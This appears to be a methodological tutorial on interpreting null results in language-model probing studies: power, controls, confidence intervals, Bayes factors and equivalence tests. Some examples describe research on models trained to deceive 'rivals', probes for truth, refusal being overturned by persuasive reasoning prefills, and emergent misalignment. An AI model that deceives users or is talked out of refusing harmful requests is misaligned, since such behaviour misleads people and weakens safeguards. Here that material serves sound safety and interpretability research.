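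Neither study measured probe accuracy, but small samples exaggerate promising results in the same way whether the outcome is a rating, a similarity score or an accuracy.

Asjad's original plan had a more basic fault. It required p < 0.05 from a signed-rank test on five functions, but with five pairs the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625, so the test would have failed however large the effect. Asjad added functions after discovering this. Simulating the plan once with a very large effect would have revealed the problem before any data collection.

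Estimates of variability from a pilot can also be wrong. From the first five textbook functions, Asjad projected that 12 would be enough to detect an effect of 0.065 on the main comparison. The functions added later varied more, and the minimum detectable effect with 12 was 0.133. Since that is twice the projection, detecting 0.065 would take about four times as many functions. Errors of this size are unsurprising with five observations. If the data follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the number of items needed could be from about a third to eight times the number planned.

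Pilot studies are still useful for finding bugs, wrong chance levels and probes that fail to train. For a power calculation, the researcher should choose the effect size based on the study's purpose and use a high estimate of the variability, to be cautious.

### Matched pairs

A researcher who can't add sentences can sometimes raise power by pairing them. Suppose the limit is 100 sentences and a probe labels single sentences with a true accuracy of 60%. With 100 unrelated sentences, power is 62%. The researcher could instead write 50 pairs that differ only in the colour in the painting, and count a pair as correct if the probe gives the "blue" version the higher score for blue. Anything that shifts both scores equally, such as the noun or the sentence length, then cancels out. If the two versions share half the variance in their scores, the probe gets 69% of the pairs right and power rises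 to 84%. If they share none, power falls from 62% to 56%, because there are only 50 items.

The benefit of pairing depends on this shared variation. Jisun reports that 50 prompts can detect a standardised effect of 0.40 in a paired design and 0.56 with independent groups. The first figure is in standard deviations of the differences and the second in standard deviations of the scores, so they are not directly comparable. If the paired scores were uncorrelated, both designs would detect the same difference in rating points. With a correlation of 0.5, the paired design needs half as many items per condition as the independent design, and with 0.75 it needs a quarter.

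Pairs take work to write, and some properties don't allow two sentences that differ in nothing else.

A researcher who compares a new probe with only a published accuracy can't pair the two probes' results item by item, and the size of the older test set limits power. In an example from *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012), power could not exceed 62% even with 100,000 test samples for the new classifier, because the old one had been tested on so few. If the older probe is available, the researcher can avoid this limit by running both probes on the same new items.

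### Continuous scores

Accuracy treats a narrow mistake and a confident one alike. A researcher can keep more of the information by analysing the probe's score for each item, with the sign reversed for green items so that higher always means better. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a t-test on them has much more power than a count of right answers:

| Test items | True accuracy | Power from right or wrong answers | Power from scores |
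|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 42% | 73% |
| 100 | 60% | 62% | 81% |

Part of the gain with 20 items comes from the binomial test's cut-off being stricter than it needs to be. In large samples, a test that counts right answers needs about 57% more items than the t-test to reach the same power.

In *Decoding visual colour from scalp electroencephalography measurements*, Hajonides, Nobre and colleagues (2021) used a score of this kind to decode which of 12 colour ranges a person was looking at. They weighted the probability their classifier gave each range by how close that range was to the true one on the colour wheel, so a near miss earned partial credit.

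Using scores may give less power than counting right answers if a few very confident mistakes outweigh many small successes, which can happen especially with an overfitted logistic probe. A test based on the ranks of the scores is less sensitive to extremes and loses only about 5% in efficiency when the scores are normally distributed. Using scores also changes the claim being tested, because scores can be higher on average for the correct label even if the probe labels no more than half the items correctly. Researchers also have to choose the score in advance, because otherwise they can try several and report the best.

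### Testing the states without a probe

If the question is only whether the states for blue and green differ, a researcher can compare the two sets directly with a two-sample test instead of training a probe. The classical version, Hotelling's T², measures the distance between the two average states relative to the variation within each group. In simulations, Rosenblatt (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found that tests based on classification accuracy detected differences less often than tests of this type. Rosenblatt examined several possible causes, including the discrete steps in which accuracy changes, inefficient use of the data, regularisation and the type of signal that accuracy tests suit.

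*Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) offers a way to keep a trained model without this loss of power. Its test uses a linear classifier's predicted probabilities instead of whether each prediction is right or wrong. For large samples, the test has the same power as Hotelling's T² to detect small differences, while two accuracy tests had less power in simulations.

In theory, using accuracy as the test statistic loses only a limited amount of power. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) proves, for normally distributed data with a known covariance, that the power of a linear classifier's accuracy improves at the best possible rate. A test based on accuracy may still need a constant multiple of the items that the best test needs. According to the paper, this loss matters when there are few samples, many dimensions and a weak signal, and small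 probing studies often have all three.

The loss of power is large in the simple model with noise in 4,096 directions. There, a direct test based on the squared distance between the average blue and green states can use every item for both estimation and testing. With 100 items, its power is about 56%, compared with 20% for a probe that trains on half the items. With 200 items, the figures are about 97% and 62%.

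Hotelling's T² can't be used in such a study because it requires more items than dimensions. The researcher can instead calculate the plain distance between the averages and compare it with the distances obtained after shuffling the labels by item, but that distance ignores correlations between dimensions.

The larger drawback of a direct test is that a positive result shows only that the two sets of states differ. It doesn't give an accuracy on new items or show that a probe trained on the available data could label them. Other differences between the two sets of sentences, such as length, can also produce a significant result. A direct test is therefore most useful as a first check, before the researcher decides whether to collect enough items for a probe.

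### One layer fixed in advance

Choosing one layer before the analysis raises the power of a 200-item study from 13% to 62% in the earlier planning table, without requiring more data. But if the property is at another layer, more items won't help. Earlier work on the same model can guide the choice.

Neuroscientists face the same choice with time windows. Hajonides and colleagues recorded over 900 trials from each of 30 people and used subsets of the data to estimate how large future studies should be. They drew between 5 and 30 people at random and kept only the first 96 to 912 trials from each. The number of people and the number of trials both strongly affected how reliably they could decode colour. For this analysis they used the window from 150 to 350 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which they had picked because decoding was particularly strong there in the full data. Their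 estimates are therefore probably somewhat optimistic even for a study that fixes the same window in advance, and a study that has to search for the window would need more data.

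## When does a probe miss information however many items it has?

If a property becomes readable only at layer 24, a linear probe at layer 16 can perform at chance whether it has 20 items or 20 million. More items also won't help if the labels don't match the distinctions the model makes, if the probe can't read the format of the information, if the measured outcome is already at its limit, or if two properties always coincide in the training items. If a probe fails to train, its training procedure needs to be fixed before more items are added.

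### Present and extractable information

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that, in theory, the states of models such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does.

Their argument uses mutual information, I(T; S), which measures how many bits a sentence S provides about a property T. The model computes its states R from the sentence alone. By the data-processing inequality, a computation on S can't add information about T, so

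I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Suppose no two sentences produce the same states. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work out the sentence from the states, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. The assumption is mild because a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, while a 20-token sentence from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes at most about 330.

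The argument applies only to text the model has already processed. In the painting study, a null result at the first "girl" is correct because the model hasn't reached the painting yet. At the final "girl", the states almost certainly contain the colour in some form, and a null result can only mean that this kind of probe didn't extract it.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can find. They also suggest that probing for linguistic properties may, in a sense, not be well grounded, since the sentence itself has the same information as the model's representation of it. But they call for a formal definition of ease of extraction. For most researchers, how easily the information can be extracted is the more useful question, because information can be present but unusable, as it is in an encrypted message for a reader without the key.

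Kriegeskorte and Douglas make a similar point about the brain. If a linear decoder can read a property from a brain region, a neuron that receives enough of the region's activity could read it too. A linear decoder may miss information in a more complex format, but when it succeeds, we also learn something about the format. The same reasoning applies to Transformers because their layers begin by taking weighted sums of the incoming state.

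*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information relative to an agent with prior beliefs and a limited amount of data. Its measure, Bayesian mutual information, doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so a layer can increase the information available to the agent by representing a property more simply. Seeing the states can also make the agent's predictions worse, because an agent with weak priors overfits when data are scarce. The overconfident probe in the description-length example had this problem.

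On this definition, a shortage of items and a difficult format both reduce the information a probe can extract, but collecting more items reliably fixes only the shortage.

### Othello and the choice of labels

Research on the board game Othello shows how much a probe's result can depend on its labels. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping each other's discs. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small Transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They then trained probes to read from its internal states whether each square was black, white or empty.

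Linear probes mislabelled at least 20% of the squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer mislabelled as few as 1.7%. This suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Most of an 80% accuracy could come from detecting which squares were empty. Averaged over a full game, about 53% of the squares have a disc, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time.

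In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes trained on these labels were more than 99% accurate at the best layers.

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so it benefits from tracking which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Let z be 1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when t × z = 1 and white when t × z = −1. On a graph of t against z, the black cases are at two opposite corners of a square and the white cases are at the other two. No line can separate the two groups, so a linear probe given only t and z can't recover the colour. Li and colleagues could generate as many games as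 they wanted, but more games wouldn't have changed this.

### When two properties always coincide

If the researchers had trained their probes only on Black's turns, the labels "black" and "mine" would have been identical. A linear probe for colour would then have worked almost perfectly on Black's turns and got almost every disc wrong on White's.

In the single-author preprint *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found the same ambiguity in probes for truth. In a simple game, a language model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it gave rivals the false bit in every evaluated trial.

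Jayabahu then trained truth probes on ally trials alone, using the state just before the model's answer. In these trials, the true bit and the answer that the task requires are always the same, so a probe could fit the labels by reading either one. Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random item with a true bit of 1 gets a higher score than a random item with a true bit of 0, where chance is 0.5. At the final layer, the average AUROC on rival trials was 0.006 across three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same held-out states, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

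The second set of probes also had about twice as many training items (700 instead of roughly 350), and Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. It does show that a linear probe could still recover the true bit, but the prompt states that bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it.

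An AUROC near zero is at least a warning that the probe has detected something. The ambiguity can also produce a score near 0.5, which looks like an ordinary null result. Suppose the probe's score is

score = a · truth + b · answer

where truth and answer are each 1 or −1. On ally trials, truth and answer are equal, so the score is (a + b) · truth. On rival trials they are opposite, so it is (a − b) · truth. If a and b are equal, the probe works on every ally trial and is at chance on rival trials. Adding more ally items can't fix this, because any combination with the same a + b gives the same scores on them.

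Jayabahu's scores on rival trials varied widely. For two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.969. For an instructed version of Qwen-7B, three runs gave 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531, and a researcher with only the second or third run would have reported a null result. We can't tell from these experiments whether a mixture of the two labels caused those scores.

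Testing on more held-out ally trials doesn't reveal the problem either. With one version of the prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes labelled every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. Researchers need labelled training items in which the two properties differ to separate them, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have any.

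### Layers and positions

In another version of the game, the prompt gives two quantities and one of two rules for working out the bit. Under one rule, the bit is 1 if the first quantity is larger, and under the other, the bit is 1 if it is smaller. The model therefore has to combine which quantity is larger with which rule applies.

Jayabahu trained separate linear probes for the two facts and for the bit on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had instructions to deceive rivals. At layers 8 and 16, the probes for both facts had an AUROC of 1.000. The probes for the bit had AUROCs of 0.442 and 0.530, around chance, even though the two facts completely determine the bit. By layer 24, the AUROC for the bit had risen to 1.000.

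A nonlinear probe could probably have decoded the bit at layer 8 by combining the two facts. But then the probe would have computed the comparison itself, and its success wouldn't have shown that the model had already computed it. This is why the linear probe's null result at layer 8 is informative, as long as the researcher limits the claim to that layer and to linear probes.

When the prompt stated the bit directly, the probe could decode it by layer 4. A layer that worked well for the stated bit would have given a null result for the inferred one, so researchers who choose a layer in advance based on earlier work should check that the earlier task required the same computation.

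Token positions don't always transfer between models. Jayabahu warns against counting back a fixed number of tokens from the end of the prompt, because chat formats end with different numbers of formatting tokens. The third token from the end may be a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma.

### Outcomes with no room to move

Studies that change a model's states and measure the effect on its behaviour can miss an effect if the behaviour is already at its maximum or minimum. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that replacing the states from one prompt with those from another had erratic effects on whether Llama-3.1-8B refused a request. The same replacement had a consistent effect on the model's moral judgements, so the intervention worked. But Llama already refused the requests 83%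 to 100% of the time, which left little room for refusal to increase.

Reblitz-Richardson considered repeating the experiment with more prompts, but calculated from the saved data that no feasible number would settle the question. Reversing the intervention, so that it removed harmful content instead of adding it, did produce consistent effects at layers 8, 12 and 14. It had almost no effect at layer 16, apparently because Llama's refusal was already determined by that layer.

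In a smaller test, Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with text suggesting that a harmful request was acceptable. This changed none of seven refusals. In a later test with a series of such texts graded by strength, a strong one changed six of ten refusals, and five of ten when the test was repeated. The original result reflected the limited range of texts tested, and adding more requests of the same kind could have made it look more convincing without showing whether a stronger text would work.

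Probe scores can also have too little room, as in the object-colour tests in *Steerable but Not Decodable*.

### Faces in the monkey brain

A recording method can also discard information before it reaches a decoder. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels, each of which contains many thousands of neurons. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* explains that averaging many voxels, which researchers long assumed would give the clearest signal, can hide information in the pattern across them. A linear classifier can use that information, but it can't undo the averaging of neurons within each voxel.

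In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) checked what fMRI decoding missed in macaque face patches, a set of brain areas involved in recognising faces. According to Neuroskeptic's summary, *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the monkeys saw five men's faces from five angles. The researchers recorded individual neurons in four monkeys and scanned five with fMRI, with one monkey in both groups.

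Decoding the scans recovered the angle of the face in every patch but not the person's identity. But recordings from individual neurons showed that patches towards the front of the brain represented identity very strongly. The contrast was especially clear in a patch called AL, where the neurons carried both kinds of information.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to weak clustering. Neurons that respond to different identities are mixed together within each voxel. As a simplified example, suppose a voxel has 10,000 neurons and each prefers one of two faces. If they all prefer the same face, the voxel's responses to the two faces differ strongly. If their preferences are random, the average difference is typically about 1% as large, and detecting it takes roughly 10,000 times as many scans, which is more than anyone could collect.

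A probe on a language model has access to every number in the hidden state, so it doesn't have this problem. But a researcher can create a similar problem by averaging the states of many tokens before training the probe, since this may make a signal at one token too weak to detect.

### What makes a positive control fair

The angle of the face was effectively a positive control in this study. The researchers could show that angle information was present, and the same procedure decoded it in every patch. Without the recordings from individual neurons, a researcher might have concluded that the procedure was sensitive enough and that the patches didn't represent identity. The control was misleading because the neurons for angle were arranged in a way that made angle much easier to decode than identity.

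A positive control should be about as hard to decode as the target property. It should also use the same number of training and test items, the same layer and position, and the same balance of labels. If the target has 100 items, only five of them positive, and the control has 2,000, the researcher should test the control on random subsets of 100 that also contain five positives.

Difficulty is usually the hardest of these to match. A 20-item test will almost always detect a control with a true accuracy of 95% but will usually miss a target with a true accuracy of 70%. Detecting the control rules out a broken procedure but gives little information about the test's power to detect the target. Several controls of increasing difficulty show more clearly where the procedure begins to fail.

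In the painting study, the researcher could use the last colour mentioned as a control. It varies from item to item, each colour is equally likely, and the researcher can probe for it in the same states. Another control is the order of the two scenes. Together, the order and the last colour determine the colour in the painting. If the painting comes second, its colour is the last one mentioned, and otherwise it is the other one. If the probe can decode both controls but not the painting's colour, the model may have both facts at that layer but not have combined them in a form that a linear probe can read, as with Jayabahu's inferred bit. If the probe can't decode the controls either, the researcher can conclude very little from the null result for the painting.

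### A control that scored below random directions

Reblitz-Richardson's main example is a positive control that failed. The study tested whether the direction associated with refusal in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lay within a "moral subspace", the three-dimensional space spanned by directions extracted from moral content. The test, which didn't use a trained probe, was to project a direction onto the subspace and measure the share of its length that remained. This share is 0 for a direction at right angles to the subspace and 1 for a direction inside it.

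For a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out moral directions one at a time and measured their projections, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.47 at the token just before the model's reply. Only 5% of random directions, drawn to match the variation in the model's states, had projections above 0.557. Since even the moral directions fell below this threshold, a low value for refusal couldn't show that refusal was outside the moral subspace.

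The cause was that the states at this token varied in only a few directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10, and a single dominant direction gives a ratio close to 1. At this token, the ratio was 14.7.

In a space with d equally important dimensions, a random direction's projection onto a three-dimensional subspace is typically about √(3/d). For d = 4,096 this is 0.03, so a projection of 0.40 would stand out. For d = 14.7 it is 0.45, which is within the range of the moral directions' projections. More prompts would give more precise estimates of these directions, but the states would still vary in too few dimensions for the test to work.

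The control did work at the tokens of the request, where the states varied in more directions. But the test can still be valid when the states vary in few directions. In GPT-OSS-20B, the control passed despite a low participation ratio, so researchers need to run the control instead of relying on the ratio.

A threshold can also be too high because one dimension dominates the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, and the threshold for random directions rose to 0.92. Almost all random directions pointed partly along that dimension, so almost any direction looked typical. Rescaling every dimension to equal variance raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39.

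### An ablation that left the information in place

Jayabahu used a positive control to check an ablation, which removes information from a model's states to test whether the model uses it. Removing the truth probe's direction from the states had no effect on the model's truthful answers to allies. This could have suggested that the model didn't use the information.

But a new probe trained on the states after the ablation still recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. Jayabahu had decided in advance to count the ablation as successful only if this value fell to 0.600 or lower. Since the information was still there, the unchanged behaviour couldn't show whether the model needed it, and Jayabahu called the result "uninterpretable rather than negative".

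Jayabahu then removed more directions, using 4,000 examples to find them. The table gives the new probe's AUROC after each removal, with an inverted score counted as successful decoding.

| Directions removed | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

Two of the results at layer 32 narrowly met the 0.600 limit. But probes trained on shuffled labels rarely exceeded about 0.58, so by that stricter standard the bit was still decodable in every case. The model's answers barely changed, and Jayabahu again drew no conclusion about whether the model used the bit.

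Using too few examples can make an ablation less thorough. The states had 3,584 dimensions, and when Jayabahu used fewer examples than dimensions to find two directions at layer 32, the AUROC after removal was 0.727 instead of 0.600. But the ablation was incomplete even with enough examples.

### Planting a signal of known size

When no natural property is a fair control, the researcher can plant an artificial signal, as in the power simulation for planning a study, but using the states from the study that produced the null result. Each item gets a new random label, with the same balance as the real labels, because using the real labels would mix the artificial signal with any weak trace of the property itself. The researcher adds a vector to the states of items with one label and subtracts it from the states of items with the other. The researcher then increases the vector's length, m, until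 it reaches the detection limit, the length at which the full analysis finds the signal 80% of the time across many sets of random labels and directions.

The length m is easier to interpret when converted to the accuracy the best possible probe would reach on the planted signal. The table gives this accuracy at the detection limit for the simple model described earlier, with a single layer and a difference-of-means probe trained on half the items.

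| Items in total | Noise in 4,096 directions | Noise in 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 53% |

With 100 items and noise in every direction, the study would reliably detect a signal only if the best possible probe could read it almost perfectly. The researcher doesn't need to know which column applies, because the recorded states already contain the real noise.

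The detection limit depends on the direction of the planted signal. A signal of a given length is harder to detect along a direction in which the states already vary a lot than along one in which they vary little. Planting signals in random directions gives an average result, but using the direction of a related property may be more realistic.

A probe can also find a planted signal but miss information that the model encodes in a different format. Li and colleagues' linear probes would have easily found a vector added for black discs and subtracted for white ones, even though they couldn't read the colours that Othello-GPT tracked. To test for this failure, the researcher can make the planted vector's sign depend on a second property, such as whose turn it is. If the two signs are equally common for each label, a linear probe has no average difference to find, however long the vector is.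 A nonlinear probe can find the signal if it has enough items, and the researcher can measure its detection limit in the same way.

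## What can a null result rule out?

Planting signals measures what a procedure could have detected. The observed score is also evidence against any true accuracy that would rarely have produced it. The painting probe got 14 of 20 answers right, which is hard to reconcile with a true accuracy of 95% but consistent with 50% or 70%.

### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies consistent with a score. For a count of right answers, its limits come from the binomial distribution. A probe with a true accuracy of 45.7% would get 14 or more out of 20 right only 2.5% of the time, and a less accurate probe would do so even less often. A probe with a true accuracy of 88.1% would get 14 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. The exact interval for the painting probe therefore runs from about 0.46 to 0.88. Across many studies, at least 95% of intervals calculated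 this way would contain the true accuracy. The calculation assumes that the items are independent and that the researchers chose the probe and layer before the test.

All four results below are null results, but they exclude very different accuracies.

| Right answers | One-sided p-value | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 20 | 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| 14 out of 20 | 0.058 | 0.46 to 0.88 |
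| 52 out of 100 | 0.38 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| 510 out of 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.48 to 0.54 |

A p-value alone can't distinguish these cases. The third and fourth p-values are similar, but only the fourth result rules out a true accuracy of 60%.

Clinical trials have the same problem. In the single-author preprint *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, Tanboga (2026) classifies a non-significant trial by comparing its confidence interval with the smallest effect that would matter to patients. Researchers must choose that threshold in advance. A trial is inconclusive if its interval includes both no effect and an effect that matters. It is negative if the interval excludes a useful benefit, and neutral if the interval also excludes serious harm. Tanboga cites a 1978 review of 71 "negative" trials, of which only 6% had at least 90% power to detect a 25% improvement.

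Suppose the researcher in the painting study decided beforehand that a true accuracy of 60% or more would matter. The result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes both 50% and every accuracy from 60% to 88%.

### Updating a belief on "not significant" and on the score

A researcher can also ask how much a null result should change their belief that the colour is decodable. Suppose they consider only two possible true accuracies, 0.70 and 0.50, and initially give each a probability of 50%. This starting probability is the prior, and the probability after seeing the evidence is the posterior.

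If they learn only that the 20-item test was not significant, they need the probability of a null result in each case. It is 0.584 if the true accuracy is 0.70 and 0.979 if it is 0.50. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for 0.70 is

(0.5 × 0.584) / (0.5 × 0.584 + 0.5 × 0.979) = 0.37

In the small study, the null result lowers the probability that the probe has a true accuracy of 0.70 only slightly, from 50% to 37%. With 100 items, a probe with that accuracy produces a null result only 0.7% of the time, and the same calculation lowers the probability to 0.7%. A null result is therefore weak evidence against a true accuracy of 0.70 in the small study and strong evidence against it in the larger one.

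If the researcher also knows the score, the conclusion for the small study reverses. The probability of exactly 14 right answers is 0.192 at a true accuracy of 0.70 and 0.037 at 0.50. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is

(0.7¹⁴ × 0.3⁶) / 0.5²⁰ = 5.2

The score is therefore about 5 times as likely under 0.70 as under 0.50, which raises the probability of 0.70 from 50% to 84%. The two calculations disagree because "not significant" covers every score from 0 to 14, and all but the highest ones are more likely under guessing.

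| Right answers out of 20 | Likelihood ratio, 0.70 against 0.50 | Posterior probability of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 15% |
| 12 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 13 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 14 | 5.2 | 84% |

With 100 items, a null result can't favour an accuracy of 0.70 over 0.50. Even the highest score that is still a null result, 58, favours 0.50 by about 7 to 1.

The 84% depends on the starting probability. A researcher who began with a 20% probability that the true accuracy was 0.70 would end at 56%. The calculation also leaves out every accuracy other than the two compared, and it assumes that the researcher chose the layer in advance. If 14 was the best score among 32 independent layers, it would be almost no evidence of decoding, because guessing alone would produce at least one score that high in 85% of studies.

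### Bayes factors

The likelihood ratio is the simplest kind of Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. Unlike a significance test, a Bayes factor can favour the null hypothesis, so researchers can use it to argue that an effect is absent.

A decodable property could produce a range of accuracies, though, so the researcher has to say how probable each one is. One choice is to treat all accuracies between 0.50 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of 14 right answers, averaged over that range, is 0.092. Dividing this by 0.037, the probability under guessing, gives a Bayes factor of 2.5 in favour of decoding.

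The table compares this choice with two others, for the painting study and for a larger study.

| Accuracy if the property is decodable | 14 out of 20 | 52 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.70 | 5.2 to 1 for decoding | about 1,100 to 1 for chance |
| Anywhere from 0.50 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 for decoding | 5.7 to 1 for chance |
| Anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60 | 2.1 to 1 for decoding | 1.2 to 1 for chance |

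The larger study is overwhelming evidence against a true accuracy of 0.70 but almost none against weak decoding. Reporting only "1,100 to 1 in favour of chance" would mislead readers who care about weak effects. A very broad alternative hypothesis can also mislead, because it gives much of its probability to high accuracies that the data easily exclude, which makes chance look better by comparison.

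Tanboga recommends repeating a Bayesian analysis with at least three priors, including an optimistic and a pessimistic one, to see whether the conclusion changes. A score of 52 out of 100 favours chance under all three alternatives in the table, but how strongly depends almost entirely on which alternative the researcher chooses.

### Why observed power adds nothing

Calculating power from the painting probe's own score added nothing to its p-value. As Tanboga explains, Hoenig and Heisey showed in 2001 why this happens: such "observed power" is only the p-value in another form. For a one-sided test at the 5% level on a normally distributed statistic, it is

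observed power = Φ(z − 1.645)

where z is the number of standard errors by which the score exceeds chance. The p-value also depends only on z. At p = 0.05, z is 1.645 and observed power is exactly 50%, whether the study has 20 items or 20,000.

Using observed power to judge a null result also leads to a paradox. Among studies with null results, those closest to significance have the highest observed power. For the painting test, observed power is 42% after a score of 14 out of 20 and 2% after a score of 10. Someone who trusts a null result more when observed power is high would conclude that a score of 14 is stronger evidence of no effect than a score of 10.

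The minimum detectable effect avoids this paradox because the researcher calculates it from the study's design. For the 20-item test, it is a true accuracy of 0.80, whatever the probe scores. A reader can tell from this figure, but not from the p-value, that the study was unlikely to detect a true accuracy of 0.65.

The minimum detectable effect is not an upper limit on the true accuracy after a null result, because a test with 80% power still misses an effect of that size 20% of the time. Only the confidence interval shows which accuracies a result rules out. With the same design, a score of 10 gives an interval that ends at 0.73 and excludes 0.80, while a score of 14 gives one that ends at 0.88 and includes 0.80.

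### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher sets a range of effects too small to matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true effect lies outside that range. Rejecting this hypothesis supports the claim that the true effect lies within the range, though it may not be exactly zero.

The standard procedure for testing equivalence uses two one-sided tests. For a band extending 10 points on either side of chance (0.50), the researcher tests whether they can reject a true accuracy of 0.60 or higher, and whether they can reject one of 0.40 or lower. The result supports equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level. In large samples, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the band.

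The 20-item study cannot pass, because rejecting 0.60 requires at most 7 right answers and rejecting 0.40 requires at least 13. Even a 100-item study passes only with 49, 50 or 51 right answers, which happens 24% of the time if the probe is guessing. The same 100-item study has 99% power to detect a true accuracy of 0.70, so a study can be large enough to detect a strong effect but too small to show that no modest effect exists.

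For 80% power, assuming that the true effect is exactly zero, the number of items needed is approximately

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance / band²

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% level of each test. The 1.28 gives each test a 10% chance of failing, so that both pass 80% of the time. The variance is for a single observation, and is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a probe that guesses.

| Claim | Items for a band of 10 points | Items for a band of 5 points |
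|---|---|---|
| One probe is close to chance | 210 | 860 |
| Two conditions with true accuracies of 70% are equally decodable | 360 in each | 1,440 in each |
| Two probes that disagree on 28% of the same items are equally accurate | 240 | 960 |

These figures are best cases because they assume a true accuracy of 50%. If it is 52%, showing that it is within 5 points of chance takes about 1,700 items, because the true value is closer to the edge of that range. A researcher who wants to rule out only accuracies above chance can drop the lower test, and then needs about 155 items to rule out 60% or higher, or about 620 to rule out 55% or higher.

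As in a power calculation, the researcher must choose a band that suits the study's purpose. Someone who claims that a layer carries no trace of a property might need to rule out 55%. Readers who disagree with the choice can compare the confidence interval with their own band.

Researchers should also set the band before they see the data, because any null result will pass if they draw the band just outside its interval. The choice of band can change the conclusion. In their preprint *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied language models that had answered a factual question correctly and then accepted a user's false correction. In one comparison, they tested whether showing the false answer as the model's own made a difference. With 167 pairs of conversations, the results supported equivalence within the 10 points they had chosen in advance, but not within 7.5 or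 5 points.

Tanboga describes a procedure in which the researcher runs the usual significance test and, if it doesn't reject its null hypothesis, runs an equivalence test. If neither test rejects its null hypothesis, the result is inconclusive, as in the painting study.

### An equivalence result that depended on the unit

A preprint by Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, shows how counting correlated rows as separate items can make a null result appear to limit how large an effect could be. Nadaf studied why training a language model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly in others. One experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct tested whether editing the weights could reduce this general tendency more than it reduced the model's ability to portray bad characters on request.

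Nadaf measured both by comparing the log-probabilities the model gave to fixed pairs of answers. The edit lowered the score for general misalignment by 0.233 and the score for portraying bad characters by 0.460. The outcome of interest was the first drop minus the second, or −0.227. Nadaf calls this difference selectivity, although it involves no control labels or trained probe. A permutation test gave p = 0.43.

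Before the experiment, Nadaf set an equivalence band of 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, inside the band, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335. On these figures, Nadaf ruled out a difference larger than 0.4 standard deviations, though not every smaller one.

But the 195 rows in the misalignment test came from only 75 prompts, and the 120 rows in the character test came from only 24 items. In the worst case, where rows from the same source are perfectly correlated, the effective numbers of items are 75 and 24. If individual scores vary equally in both tests, the standard error of the difference grows by a factor of

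√[(1/75 + 1/24) / (1/195 + 1/120)] = 2.0

The first test alone gives √(195/75) = 1.6, which understates the worst case because the second test has more rows per item.

With the larger factor, the interval widens to about −0.58 to 0.37 and the minimum detectable effect rises to about 0.68. The lower limit is then well outside the band, so the result no longer shows that the effect lies within it. Even the smaller factor would move the lower limit to −0.48. If the correlation is the same in both tests, a correlation above about 0.2 is enough to push the lower limit outside the band.

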